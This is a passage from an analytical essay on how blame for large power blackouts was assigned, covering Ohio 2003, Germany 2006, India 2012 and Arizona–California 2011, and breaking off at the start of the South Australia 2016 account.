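Under cause 1b, NERC called the operators "complicit" because they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before suspecting a fault. On NERC's own timeline the gap was 88 minutes, from 14:14 to the call at 15:42. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time. The alarm processor had also failed before, though in different ways, and one FirstEnergy employee told investigators that alarm failures were not unusual. Operators who knew that should have questioned the lack of alarms sooner.

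The log of one operator, at the control room's western desk, has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms. If he wrote it then, he kept a vital fact from his colleagues for nearly an hour and a half. NERC thought he had added it afterwards, using the time of the last known alarm. That is more likely, because investigators found no recording or interview to suggest that anyone discussed the failure before 15:42.

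The operators could also have run a contingency analysis. FirstEnergy's state estimator ran every 30 minutes, and the company expected its staff to run the analysis by hand when they had doubts about the state of the grid. Steve Morgan, a FirstEnergy vice president, told investigators that the operators had all the tools and information to do it. The loss of Eastlake 5 was reason enough to run one. But the automatic version had caused problems since the company installed it in 1995, and FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analyses. Investigators also could not determine whether the model was receiving accurate data that afternoon.

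Even after the operators realised they were in trouble, they did not clearly warn MISO or the neighbouring companies, and they never declared an emergency. NERC counted the failure to warn others as a violation of its rules. FirstEnergy had not given the operators specific criteria for declaring an emergency, simulator training or formal preparation for emergencies, but they needed none of these to phone MISO and report that the alarms were down.

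The operators' most serious lapse was probably at 15:19, when they missed a fair chance to discover what was wrong. It is hard to blame them for much before then beyond the missing contingency analysis. But in the 15:19 call, an outside company reported the same event for the second time, now with a technician's confirmation, and Chamberlin–Harding had been out for 13 minutes. Going through the breaker displays would have been slow, but the displays were updating again and would have shown the open line. Still, no one who called FirstEnergy that afternoon is recorded as telling its operators to shed load, whereas a dispatcher had repeatedly told the New York operator what to do.

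### Whether load shedding could have stopped it

Both inquiries concluded that load shedding could have kept the blackout in Ohio. The Task Force's simulations showed that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed would have reduced the flow on that line almost to its limit. NERC put the amount needed at 2,000 MW after the third major line failed at 15:41:35, and at 2,500 MW after a substation failure at 15:59 took out five more of the smaller lines.

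NERC also found that FirstEnergy had neither an effective plan for reducing load nor an adequate ability to do it, manually or automatically. The company had few breakers that operators could open remotely to disconnect customers. Its emergency plan was for electricity shortages and relied on staff going to substations to cut off groups of customers in rotation. Operators would have had to use this method to disconnect about a sixth of the company's load, all in one part of its area, within 24 minutes, or the 2,500 MW within seven minutes.

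The simulations therefore show what the grid needed, but very little about what the people on shift could have done. The Task Force doubted that shedding even a large amount of load would have worked by 15:46, about when FirstEnergy's operators first saw the extent of their problem. According to its modelling, however, shedding 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have lowered the loading on Star–South Canton from 91 to 81 percent of its emergency rating. The tree would probably have brought that line down anyway, but the Task Force thought Sammis–Star would then have held. To achieve this, the operators would have had to cut off a large part of two cities while they thought all their lines were in service.

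Operators with working alarms didn't solve the problem either. AEP's operators could see the overload on Star–South Canton, and at 15:35 they asked PJM for 350 MW of relief through a procedure that cancels scheduled power sales and usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The relief would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. While they discussed it, the PJM operator had to ask what a blue highlight on his screen meant. PJM later compared notes with MISO about the lines each had lost, and NERC's investigators heard "an eerie lack of urgency" in the recording. The Task Force noted that operators at all these organisations had the authority to order emergency action and none did, so FirstEnergy's operators might well have hesitated too, even with perfect information.

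Automatic load shedding would have avoided most of these difficulties. Some grid companies had relays that disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low, without an operator having to notice anything. FirstEnergy had none around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW, automatically or by hand, would have averted the blackout. If so, the absence of such relays seems to have been necessary for the blackout in NERC's sense, and it is odd that NERC listed it among the lesser deficiencies. NERC's reason was that the nine causes were sufficient without the others, but they were sufficient only on a grid without such relays.

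### From the reports to the headlines

The press drew very different conclusions from the same findings. After the Task Force released its final report, Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) said the Task Force attributed the blackout to "operator error, line maintenance issues, and the lack of reactive power". Only the second item is close to what the Task Force found. It had written that the shortage of reactive power was not itself a cause, but that poor management of reactive power was. Under the heading "inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy", it listed five control-room failings, all in the company's procedures, tools or internal communication. "Operator" may have meant the company, but a reader would more likely take it to mean a person in the control room.

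The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* blamed the company, quoting Allison Silverstein, an adviser at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, who said the blackout would have been "a local Ohio problem" if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 MW. This is fair criticism of the company, which could have equipped itself to do that at any time in the previous years, but readers could easily take it as criticism of the people on shift, who could not cut off that much load. Five months earlier, Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, had summarised the interim report as blaming plant shutdowns and an overburdened grid. That summary leaves out the alarms and the trees, and a line that failed at 44 percent of its rating was not overburdened.

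News of the programming error led to another account of the blackout. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reported that FirstEnergy's employees had failed to act because their computers weren't working, which is the right order of events. GE Energy (2004) objected in February to suggestions that its software had caused the blackout, and said that operators "had access to the accurate information the system was designed to deliver". This was true of the measurements, but it also suited the vendor, whose engineers had found the coding error about four months earlier.

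Formal responsibility stayed with organisations. NERC identified seven violations of its standards, four by FirstEnergy and three by the reliability coordinators. It told FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM to correct their failings, but its standards were voluntary and it had no legal power to penalise violations.

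## Germany 2006 and India 2012: authority divided between control centres

In Ohio, the reliability coordinators MISO and PJM each lacked information that the other had. In two later blackouts, the control rooms with crucial information could not act on it directly. In Germany in 2006, one company could relieve an overloaded line but overlooked the relevant limit, while its neighbour knew the limit but could only telephone the first company. In India in 2012, regional control centres knew which line was in danger and could order states to relieve it, but their orders had hardly any effect.

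### A ship on the Ems

The Meyerwerft shipyard in Papenburg needed to take the cruise ship Norwegian Pearl down the river Ems to the North Sea. The ship would pass too close beneath a 380-kilovolt double line between Conneforde and Diele for the line to stay live, so the grid company E.ON Netz had to switch it off. E.ON had done this for ships 14 times since 1995.

The yard first asked for 01:00 on 5 November 2006. E.ON's planners found no breach of the N-1 rule and informed two neighbouring grid companies, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both calculated that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON and TenneT also agreed to reduce cross-border trading capacity between their grids by 350 MW for those hours.

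Around noon on 3 November the yard asked to move the disconnection three hours earlier, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON provisionally agreed because it expected higher demand and less wind power at that hour, and therefore less power flowing from east to west. The two main inquiries disagree about how carefully it checked. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid companies, contradicts itself. One passage mentions a new analysis that found no breach of the rule, and another mentions only an estimate from experience. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, questioned the company and visited its control room. Its *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007) reports that it found no N-1 calculation and no simulation.

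E.ON did not tell RWE and TenneT about the new time until the evening of 4 November, about three hours before the disconnection was due, when it was too late to reduce the trade. It is doubtful that earlier notice would have allowed a reduction, although the Bundesnetzagentur thought it might have. According to UCTE, trades became firm at about 08:00 on the day before delivery, and the yard called four hours later. Earlier notice would still have given the neighbours more than a day to study the new plan. E.ON could also have refused the yard's request.

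### Thirty-two minutes in northern Germany

At 21:29 E.ON's operators calculated the flows with the Ems line out of service and found no line over its limit. The N-1 rule also required them to test the loss of one more element, but they did not run that test and assumed from experience that the grid would survive. RWE ran an N-1 calculation, which showed that its own grid was secure, and both neighbours agreed to the disconnection. E.ON opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39.

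E.ON's control room immediately received warnings of high flows on two other lines. The company's rules allowed a temporary overload of 25 percent, so the operators saw no need to act at once. At 21:41 they called RWE to ask whether everything was in order. RWE said it was, but pointed out its limits on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connected the two companies' grids and was carrying about 1,780 amperes (A).

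| Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line | E.ON's end | RWE's end |
|---|---|---|
| Current the line can carry continuously | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Upper warning level | 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest current the company would accept | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Current at which the protection relay disconnects the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |
| Margin before disconnection at 1,900 A | 1,100 A | 200 A |

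Relays at the two ends of a line can legitimately have different settings, because each has to suit the equipment around it. But either relay can disconnect the line, so the lower setting determines the margin. An operator using E.ON's figures would have thought the margin was more than five times as large as it was.

Between 22:05 and 22:07 the current rose to about 1,900 A. RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON's operators could have asked power stations to change their output, but that would have taken at least 15 minutes. They decided instead to join two busbars at Landesbergen (busbars are the conductors that a substation's lines connect to), which they expected to reduce the current on the line by about 80 A. They made the connection at 22:10:11 without calculating its effect or consulting RWE again. UCTE later simulated the connection and found that it increased the current by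 67 A. Two seconds after the operators joined the busbars, the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line.

By 22:10:29 other lines had failed across Germany, Austria, Hungary and Croatia, and the European grid had split into three parts. The western part had lost about 8,900 MW of imports, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz within eight seconds. Many small wind and heat-and-power plants disconnected automatically, which made the shortage worse. Relays and, in a few places, operators shed about 17,000 MW of load. UCTE counted more than 15 million households without power, whereas the Bundesnetzagentur reported about 15 million people, which would be far fewer households. The companies reconnected the three parts after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in under two hours.

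### The broken rule and the wrong limit

Explanations for the blackout changed quickly. On 5 November DW's *Lights Out* (2006) blamed a surge in German demand caused by cold weather. On 13 November the European Parliament (2006) heard that the precise cause was still unknown. Two days later, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006), E.ON presented a report in which it blamed "errors of human assessment" and ruled out a technical failure. This explanation drew attention away from the equipment E.ON had given its staff.

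There was still a good deal of truth in it. Of all the operators discussed so far, E.ON's most plainly broke a rule. The company's own instructions required them to check the N-1 rule before opening the Ems line. The operation was planned, and there was no emergency to distract them. They had a tool for the calculation and could have made the ship wait while they used it.

The mismatched limits are a partial defence for the operators. UCTE calculated that, just after the disconnection, the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the current at Wehrendorf above 2,100 A and disconnected the line there. The same calculation with E.ON's figures might have given a current between 2,000 A and 2,550 A, a range the company accepted for up to an hour. The operators could therefore have done the calculation correctly and still missed the danger on that line.

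But a full set of calculations would have exposed other problems that did not depend on RWE's relay. UCTE found heavily loaded double lines elsewhere on E.ON's grid where losing one circuit would have overloaded the other, in some cases by more than the 25 percent that E.ON tolerated. The wrong limit therefore does little to excuse the missing check before 21:38.

It explains more of what happened afterwards, because operators who thought the relay would act only at 3,000 A had little reason to hurry. But RWE said it had sent E.ON the correct figures in writing in September 2003, and the Bundesnetzagentur could not explain why the control room had not taken them into account. RWE also mentioned them by telephone, at 21:41 according to the regulator and by 21:52 at the latest on UCTE's account. That left at least 18 minutes before the line failed, just enough to change the output of power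 stations. E.ON's operators knew about this remedy, and the company had used it during an earlier disconnection for the shipyard.

The Bundesnetzagentur accepted that the operators had made wrong decisions but considered "human failure" too one-sided a conclusion. German grid companies generally ran N-1 calculations automatically, usually every 15 minutes. RWE's ran at 21:20, 21:35, 21:50 and 22:05. E.ON's control room had no automatic calculation, so its operators had to choose one element to remove, then another to check, and work through the combinations one at a time. E.ON also left them to decide when a calculation was necessary. UCTE's handbook required companies to monitor the N-1 rule "at any time" without specifying how often to calculate. An operator who had seen earlier ships pass safely could have believed that experienced judgement was a sufficient check.

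That belief became hard to defend once the warnings arrived at 21:39. The Bundesnetzagentur found it incomprehensible that nobody ran the calculation even then. The operators therefore bear some personal fault, though less than the phrase "human failure" suggests. E.ON is more at fault because it relied on staff to think of a basic safety check and do it by hand. An automatic calculation would still have required judgement, since, as the regulator pointed out, it is worthless if staff ignore or misread the result.

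RWE's operators had the right limit and regular calculations, yet they too agreed to the disconnection. Their calculations covered failures on RWE's grid and its connecting lines but not failures inside E.ON's grid, because no European rule defined how much of a neighbour's grid to include. They could truthfully report that their own grid was secure. The two control rooms together had nearly all the information needed to discover that the wider grid was insecure, but neither was responsible for combining it. When the current rose, RWE could not solve the problem alone, because the two power stations on its side that might have helped were already at full output.

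Because the grid was already insecure, UCTE did not count E.ON's last switching step as a cause, though it looks like the obvious mistake. This seems fair, since the operators had about three minutes, and German law and company procedure required them to try free measures, such as switching, before paying power stations to change their output. E.ON also argued that the flow had changed suddenly and unforeseeably. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the European regulators' group ERGEG did not find this convincingly supported, and UCTE described such changes as normal around 22:00.

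Public blame fell mainly on the company. In January 2007 the EU's energy commissioner, Andris Piebalgs, blamed structural weaknesses in the European grid and two serious errors by the "manager" of E.ON's network, meaning the grid company rather than a person, according to Agence Europe's *Responsibility for 4 November power cuts laid at door of E.ON* (2007). UCTE declined to judge liability. A TenneT executive led its investigation, which relied on information from the companies. The Bundesnetzagentur's report announced no fine and named no operator. The regulator told E.ON to install automatic calculations, which the company was already planning, and to define when staff had to calculate by hand until then.

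### One line between western and northern India

India's grid had a clearer chain of command. Each state had a control centre, called a load despatch centre. Regional centres and a national centre ranked above the state centres. The regional centres could instruct the state centres, much as a reliability coordinator instructs a grid company. POSOCO, a subsidiary of the state-owned grid company POWERGRID, managed the national grid.

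States scheduled in advance how much power they would draw. A state that took more than its schedule paid a charge that depended on the grid's frequency. This arrangement had improved the frequency since its introduction in 2002, but frequency is practically the same across a connected grid, so it cannot show that a particular line is overloaded. The government's Enquiry Committee (2012) found that when the frequency was close to 50 hertz, the charge was nominal and states tended to depart from their schedules.

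In late July 2012 the connections between the western and northern regions were weak. POWERGRID had taken one circuit of the Bina–Gwalior–Agra line out of service on 28 July to upgrade it. Other lines were out because of insulator problems, and staff had disconnected more to prevent high voltages. The remaining Bina–Gwalior–Agra circuit was effectively the only main link. Firstpost's *Northern grid almost failed a day before collapse* (2012) reported that the flow of power at 15:10 on 29 July became so heavy that POSOCO later called it "a near miss situation".

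At 02:00 the next morning the northern region was importing about 5,700 MW, and some of its states were drawing more power than scheduled. The northern regional centre told them to shed load, and the western centre told its members to reduce generation. The Enquiry Committee examined the written messages and telephone recordings and concluded that the regional operators had made "desperate efforts". The state centres' logs recorded load shedding, but the flow on the line hardly fell.

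At 02:33:11 a protection relay disconnected the Bina–Gwalior section, which was carrying about 1,450 MW. The section had no fault, and its conductors could carry the current. The relay had responded to heavy load and low voltage as if they were a distant fault, as the relay on Sammis–Star had in Ohio. Within four seconds, the northern region lost its remaining connections. The region, which had a load of about 36,000 MW, soon collapsed and was not fully restored until 16:00.

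The same section failed in the same way at 13:00 on 31 July, although it was carrying less real power than the day before. More reactive power was flowing, and the voltage at Bina had fallen to 362 kilovolts. For a given total flow, the impedance such a relay measures is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at 362 kilovolts it is 18 percent lower than at the normal 400 and closer to the level at which the relay acts. An operator watching only the megawatts could not have known how close the line was to disconnecting.

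This time the northern, eastern and north-eastern regions collapsed, with a combined load of about 48,000 MW. The four connected regions normally supplied 75,000 to 80,000 MW, according to POSOCO's *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012). Almost 700 million people were without electricity, according to DP Tribune's *India Faces up to Its Failing Grid* (2013). Most of the supply was back within two to eight hours, depending on the region.

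### Orders without enforcement

The regional operators had the knowledge and formal authority covered by the four questions. They saw that the line was overloaded, identified what would relieve it and gave the orders. But they depended on the state centres to disconnect customers, as the dispatcher near Albany in 1977 had depended on Con Edison's operator. The dispatcher was trying to persuade one hesitant man, whereas India's regional centres were dealing with several state organisations that had a reason not to comply. A state that obeyed would have to cut off its own customers to protect a line in another region.

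The penalties were too weak to change that. The Enquiry Committee called the maximum fine under the Electricity Act 2003 "meager" compared with the damage that disobedience could cause. States did not always pay the fines that the central regulator imposed, and they often did not pay the charges for taking too much power. Disobedience had long been a problem, and a state could reasonably expect to lose very little by ignoring an instruction unless the grid collapsed.

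The state operators may not have been personally defiant, because the state centres lacked autonomy. A government committee had reported in August 2008 on how to separate the centres from outside influence, but much of the work remained undone four years later. An operator on a night shift may not have been free to black out part of the state without approval from above. After the second collapse, the Central Electricity Authority, the government's technical body, asked for senior and experienced officials to be present in control centres for at least a week, presumably because it doubted that the usual shifts could manage alone.

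Even the national centre was unsure of its powers. It set limits on how much power could pass between regions and lowered them for planned outages but not unplanned ones. Its officials told the Enquiry Committee that the limits applied to trades settled the day before, that recalculating them took specialist studies, and that the rules did not allow extra charges when an unplanned outage had caused the congestion. The committee accepted that operators on shift could not do the studies. But the restriction on charges came from a procedure that the centre itself had written and the regulator had approved, and the committee found no such restriction in the regulations.

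The control centres' state estimators were also slow and unreliable because data from many substations was missing, and the centres had no regular way to assess whether the grid was secure. This mattered less than it had in Ohio because the regional operators already knew which line needed relief.

The failure to comply extended to automatic equipment. The northern region was supposed to have relays that would shed about 4,000 MW of load when the frequency fell too low, and others that would shed about 6,000 MW when it fell too fast. Together they should have covered far more than the roughly 5,800 MW of imports that the region lost on 30 July, but they provided almost no relief. The Enquiry Committee thought that the grid could have survived if the relays had worked. It also found that regulators and grid bodies had concentrated on states that took too much power and had not treated breaches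 of the security rules seriously. A regional centre could see a state ignore an instruction, but it had much less chance of noticing that a relay would not work before the grid needed it.

Nobody could have intervened in the four seconds after the line failed on 30 July, but there had been time to act earlier. More than 11 hours had passed since the near miss, and the upgrade had weakened the link for longer than that. The second collapse came another 34 hours later, with similar lines again out of service. The national centre reduced the limits on the lines between regions only after that collapse. This weakens the case for blaming only the states, because POWERGRID and the national centre could have acted on the weakened network without asking any state to black out its customers. Lower limits would not have stopped the states from exceeding their schedules, but they would have left more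 spare capacity on the line.

POSOCO's account put more emphasis on the states. Indian Express' *Grid indiscipline main cause of collapse* (2012) summarised its preliminary findings, which included "rampant grid indiscipline by northern states" alongside line outages and failed protection. The charge of indiscipline fairly described the overdrawing, but it came from the organisation responsible for managing the grid. The Enquiry Committee concluded that no single factor was responsible, although the heads of POSOCO and POWERGRID had assisted it.

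The consequences again fell on organisations. The central regulator opened an investigation into the states' overdrawing, according to Down To Earth's *Northern power grid on the blink*. India's state auditor, the CAG, extended an audit of POWERGRID to cover POSOCO's management of the grid and published the results in *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014). The Enquiry Committee recommended reviewing the penalties and giving control centres more autonomy. Both changes would be needed, because higher fines alone would put more pressure on state operators without giving them the freedom to obey.

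## Arizona and California 2011: a technician's missed step and the companies that were fined

On 8 September 2011, San Diego and parts of Arizona and northern Mexico lost power. The grid company Arizona Public Service (APS) pointed to an employee the same day, whereas E.ON had blamed human error 11 days after the German blackout. According to APS's *Cause of Widespread Outage Under Investigation* (2011), the blackout "appears to be related to a procedure an APS employee was carrying out" at its North Gila substation near Yuma. APS added that the outage should normally have stayed within the Yuma area and that investigators would concentrate on why it had not.

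The headlines were blunter. The Daily Herald ran *Utility worker mistake cuts power to 5 million in Southwest, Mexico*, and LAist ran *D'oh! San Diego & Southwestern U.S. Blackout Blamed On Just One Worker*. APS had not yet confirmed a mistake, and its vice president Daniel Froetscher refused to say whether there had been one, according to AP's *Employee removing equipment likely caused outage*. He did say that the grid should have compensated for the loss of the line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility officials seek to learn why safeguards failed in blackout*.

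The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) confirmed the headlines' account that the technician had made a mistake, but it also agreed with Froetscher that the grid should have survived it. By then the public account had changed too, as KESQ's headline *Feds cite poor planning for 2011 blackout* (2012) indicates.

### The switching order

The technician had to isolate a series capacitor bank, which lets a long line carry more power, on the 500-kilovolt line from Hassayampa to North Gila. The line was part of the main route from Arizona to San Diego. He had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before, and APS had a written switching order for this bank. An APS operator read steps 6 to 16 to him. He repeated each step and marked it on his copy, and he began work only after they had gone through them all.

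The technician did step 6 correctly but wrote the time on the line for step 8. He was preoccupied with getting a maintenance crew to help with a later step and spent several minutes in conversations about it. When he looked at the order again, his entry made it look as if step 9 came next, so he skipped steps 7 and 8.

Step 8 was to close a switch that would carry the line's current around the capacitor bank. With almost no current left in the bank, the technician could have safely opened the hand-cranked switch in step 9. Because he had missed step 8, the hand-cranked switch began to arc as he opened it. He could not close it again, so he stayed beneath the arcing line and kept cranking, hoping to open the switch far enough to break the arc. At 15:27:39 the arcs on two of the line's three phases touched, and protection relays disconnected the line within 43 milliseconds.

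The technician had a correct procedure, the experience to follow it, the authority to do the work and no emergency to hurry him. No faulty screen or undisclosed setting excuses his error. But the error was a slip of attention, and the procedure did little to protect against that. Before he started, the operator confirmed that he understood all 11 steps, but that check could not detect that he later missed two. A call to the operator before he opened the switch would probably have caught the omission.

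### Eleven minutes

The line was carrying 1,391 MW, below its limit of about 1,800 MW. It had failed several times before, most recently on 7 July, without causing a cascade. Under the N-1 rule, its loss should have been harmless, but FERC and NERC found that the grid did not meet the rule that afternoon.

Power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. The southern route included APS's line. The northern route consisted of five 230-kilovolt lines from the San Onofre nuclear station. The middle route ran through the lower-voltage networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a public utility in southern California, and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. When the southern route went out of service, most of its power moved to the northern route and about 23 percent moved to the two networks in the middle.

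Southern California Edison, another grid company, had an automatic scheme at San Onofre that would disconnect all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes (A). FERC and NERC's reconstruction shows how equipment failures elsewhere pushed the current past that limit.

| Time | What disconnected | Current on the northern route afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | APS's 500-kilovolt line | 5,900 A |
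| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers | 6,600 A |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer, then lines, generators and customers nearby | Up to 7,800 A, settling at 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers and a power station around Yuma and southern IID | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A line in southern IID | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | Generators in Mexico | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The line between IID and San Diego | 8,700 A |
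| 15:38:21 | All five northern lines | – |

San Diego, Yuma and the Mexican part of the network were now cut off from the rest of the grid, with too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected up to three quarters of San Diego's load within 1.3 seconds, but power stations shut down as well. By 15:38:38 about 2.7 million customers had no power.

### What each control room knew

The clearest warning was on a display that nobody at IID had open. Forty-four minutes before APS's line failed, IID's contingency analysis calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would load the other to about 139 percent of its normal rating, enough for a relay to disconnect it. The software gave no audible alarm or pop-up message. Operators had to open the right page to see the colour-coded result, and IID did not require them to keep it on screen. If the operator had seen the warning and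 reduced the load on the transformers, he could have limited the damage when APS's line failed.

The operator should have looked at the results, but he might well have done nothing if he had. IID's analysis had produced similar warnings on several days that summer, and the company's practice was to wait until one transformer failed and then start more generation. The company had thus taught him to expect that he could deal with the problem later. On most of those days there would have been just enough time. On 8 September, however, both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds of the line failure, and IID's quickest turbines needed about ten minutes. FERC and NERC saw no indication that IID would have acted in advance whatever the results showed.

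IID's operators could see only one or two substations into their neighbours' networks, so they could not see that APS's line had failed. They saw the load on their transformers jump, but within three seconds it exceeded the meters' range and the readings were no longer accurate.

The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the reliability coordinator for the whole western grid, could see much more. Its operator called APS promptly about the line and noticed that the Coachella Valley transformers had disconnected. But APS had told WECC that the line would be back within minutes, and the operator was waiting for that. WECC gave no orders during the event. It had two operators in each of its two offices, and it received so many alarms and telephone calls that the operator responsible for studies had to leave that work to help.

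APS could not have restored the line so quickly. Losing the line had increased the phase angle between its ends, the difference in timing between their alternating voltages, from 20 to about 72 degrees. A relay prevented reconnection above 60 degrees. To reduce the angle enough, generation at each end would have had to change by about 1,800 MW. APS had trained its operators to deal with large phase angles but had given them no way to measure the angle while the line was dead. The operators spoke in good faith but were overconfident, and the other control rooms may have lost most of the time available because of their assurance.

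The California ISO, which manages most of the state's high-voltage grid, saw that the northern route was above its limit of 2,500 MW. Its operators believed they had 30 minutes to correct this, and at 15:35 they called on a generator that took 20 minutes to start. The ISO could not see IID's transformers disconnect or monitor how close the San Onofre scheme was to operating, and no other control room was monitoring that either.

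San Diego Gas & Electric had no warning, according to Newsday's *Repair job caused Southwest blackout*. The company later estimated that it could have shed about 240 MW in two and a half minutes. FERC and NERC thought that operators might have prevented the separation if they had known about the 8,000 A threshold and had a procedure for shedding load as the current approached it. Shedding 240 MW might not have been enough, because it would have lowered the current by about 620 A, from the final 8,700 A to slightly above the threshold. However, shedding load early might also have kept some other equipment in service.

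The Western Area Power Administration's state estimator had stopped solving at 13:59, which left the agency without contingency analysis, but the agency told nobody. WECC's own analysis showed that the next failure would push parts of the agency's network past their limits, but WECC did not know that the agency could no longer detect this itself. FirstEnergy's operators had similarly failed to report in 2003 that their alarms were not working.

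### The 27 findings

None of the 27 findings listed by FERC and NERC concerns the technician's mistake, and ten are about planning. APS relied on seasonal studies and a manual it produced once a year, and did not study the next day's conditions. IID was supposed to run a study for each day, but between April and October it ran them no more than twice a week on average and otherwise reused old results. Its model for 8 September assumed midsummer conditions, with over 1,000 MW more generation in the area than was available. The weather was still hot, but power stations had begun their autumn maintenance.

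Other companies paid little attention to IID's 92-kilovolt network in their studies, because the definition of the main grid generally covered only equipment at 100 kilovolts or above. When APS's line failed, about 12 percent of its power moved onto that network.

Poor data sharing made the planning worse. More than 600 MW of the missing generation was at a single Mexican power station. The California ISO had published the outage on its website, but neither IID nor APS knew about it. WECC collected outage reports from all the companies, but its system did not let them see one another's entries. The inquiry simulated the loss of APS's line with another 600 MW supplied at the substation where that power station connected and an equal reduction in Arizona. In that simulation, the load on the Coachella Valley transformers was about 111 percent of their normal rating, which was too low for the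 relays to disconnect them.

The findings on real-time tools include the silent display at IID and the lost contingency analysis at the federal agency. APS owned a state estimator and contingency analysis software, but neither was operational. WECC's planning and real-time models had impedances for the Coachella Valley transformers that differed by a factor of two, which caused an error of about 16 percent in the transformers' calculated loading.

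The operators had so little time because of the relay settings. IID had set the Coachella Valley relays to act at 127 percent of the transformers' normal rating because the transformers were rare and expensive. The loss of APS's line raised the load to 130 percent. A reliability standard required a setting of at least 150 percent for more important equipment. That setting would have kept the transformers in service at first and might have given IID's operators time to act.

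At Ramon, by contrast, an accidental relay setting kept the transformer in service for about four extra minutes. IID had meant the relay to act at 120 percent, but someone had set it at 207 percent. IID later changed the setting to 120 percent, which FERC and NERC thought increased the risk of another cascade.

Two automatic schemes then caused much of the blackout. One shut down the generators in Mexico to protect an IID transformer that was at only 38 percent of its normal rating. The simulation suggests that if it had disconnected just the line between IID and San Diego, the current on the northern route would have settled at about 7,730 A and San Diego would have kept its power. Southern California Edison had never studied how the other scheme, at San Onofre, would affect the wider grid, because the company classified it as a last-resort device and thought such devices were exempt. FERC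 and NERC calculated that if this scheme had operated accidentally on an otherwise normal day, it could have blacked out San Diego when local demand was above 3,500 MW, as it was for 851 hours in 2010.

### Who paid

NERC's standards had become mandatory since the Ohio blackout, so this time the authorities could impose penalties. They reached six settlements, and Energy Policy Update's *Feds settle on final 2011 Southwest blackout penalty* (2015) lists them. For the settlements with Southern California Edison, the California ISO and the federal agency, the reasons in the table are criticisms from the 2012 inquiry, which may differ from the violations in the settlements themselves.

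| Organisation | Civil penalty | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| APS | $3.25 million | Breaches of the standards on transmission operations |
| IID | $12 million | Breaches of ten requirements on operations and planning |
| Southern California Edison | $650,000 | No study of the San Onofre scheme's effects |
| California ISO | $6 million | No means of monitoring the San Onofre scheme |
| Western Area Power Administration | None | Failure to report that it had lost its contingency analysis |
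| WECC | $16 million | Failure to identify and prevent breaches of operating limits |

APS's alleged failings included poor communication with its neighbours after the line failed, according to Utility Dive. IID had failed to coordinate its plans with neighbouring networks, Utility Dive also reported, and had a history of violations. The settlement gave IID credit for cooperating, according to The Hill's *Utility to pay $12M for 2011 Southwest blackout*.

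WECC's penalty was the largest. FERC (2015) announced that WECC had violated nine requirements, had been unaware of what the two automatic schemes could do, and had used an inadequate method for setting operating limits. WECC neither admitted nor denied the violations.

Most of this money went to reliability improvements rather than fines. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) required IID to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and NERC, and the other $9 million went to improvements. WECC paid $3 million in cash and put $13 million into improvements. Across all the settlements, about $10 million of the $37.9 million was cash. The improvements included a large battery and more operators for the reliability coordinator.

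The Western Area Power Administration paid no penalty because it was a federal agency, so the lack of a fine is little evidence of how well it had performed. FERC had argued that it could fine federal agencies for breaking the reliability standards, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in August 2014, in a case brought by another federal power agency.

### What the missed step explains

The technician's mistake explains why the line failed at 15:27. Without it, San Diego would very probably have kept its power that evening, so the mistake was a necessary cause of the blackout. But lightning could have disconnected the same line just as suddenly and caused much the same overloads. Grid companies follow the N-1 rule because they cannot prevent every such failure, whether it comes from weather or human error.

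The penalties broadly match that view. APS, whose technician started the sequence, paid less than a tenth of the total, while WECC, which had no part in the switching, paid more than two fifths. The amounts are only a rough guide to blame, because regulators also considered matters such as past violations and cooperation.

All six settlements were with organisations, so no individual paid a penalty. The reliability standards apply to organisations, so the technician could not have been fined for breaching them. FERC and NERC did not name him in their report or say whether APS had disciplined him.

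## South Australia 2016 and Curaçao 2025: automatic settings the operators did not know about

The technician in Arizona missed a step in the written instructions in front of him. In South Australia in 2016 and on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 2025, by contrast, automatic equipment behaved in ways that nobody had clearly explained to the operators.

The South Australian blackout on 28 September 2016 cut off all 850,000 customers in the state and set off a national argument about renewable energy, in which critics blamed the varying output of wind farms. Six months later, InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) reported that the key factor was instead a "previously unknown technical setting". The article was based on *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the report of an inquiry by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the wholesale electricity market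 in eastern and southern Australia and manages the security of the grid there. AEMO was therefore investigating an event that its own control rooms had handled.

### Six voltage dips in a minute and a half

Just before the blackout, customers were using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas-fired power stations 330 MW, and two links to the neighbouring state of Victoria 613 MW. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres an hour then damaged transmission lines at two places about 170 kilometres apart.

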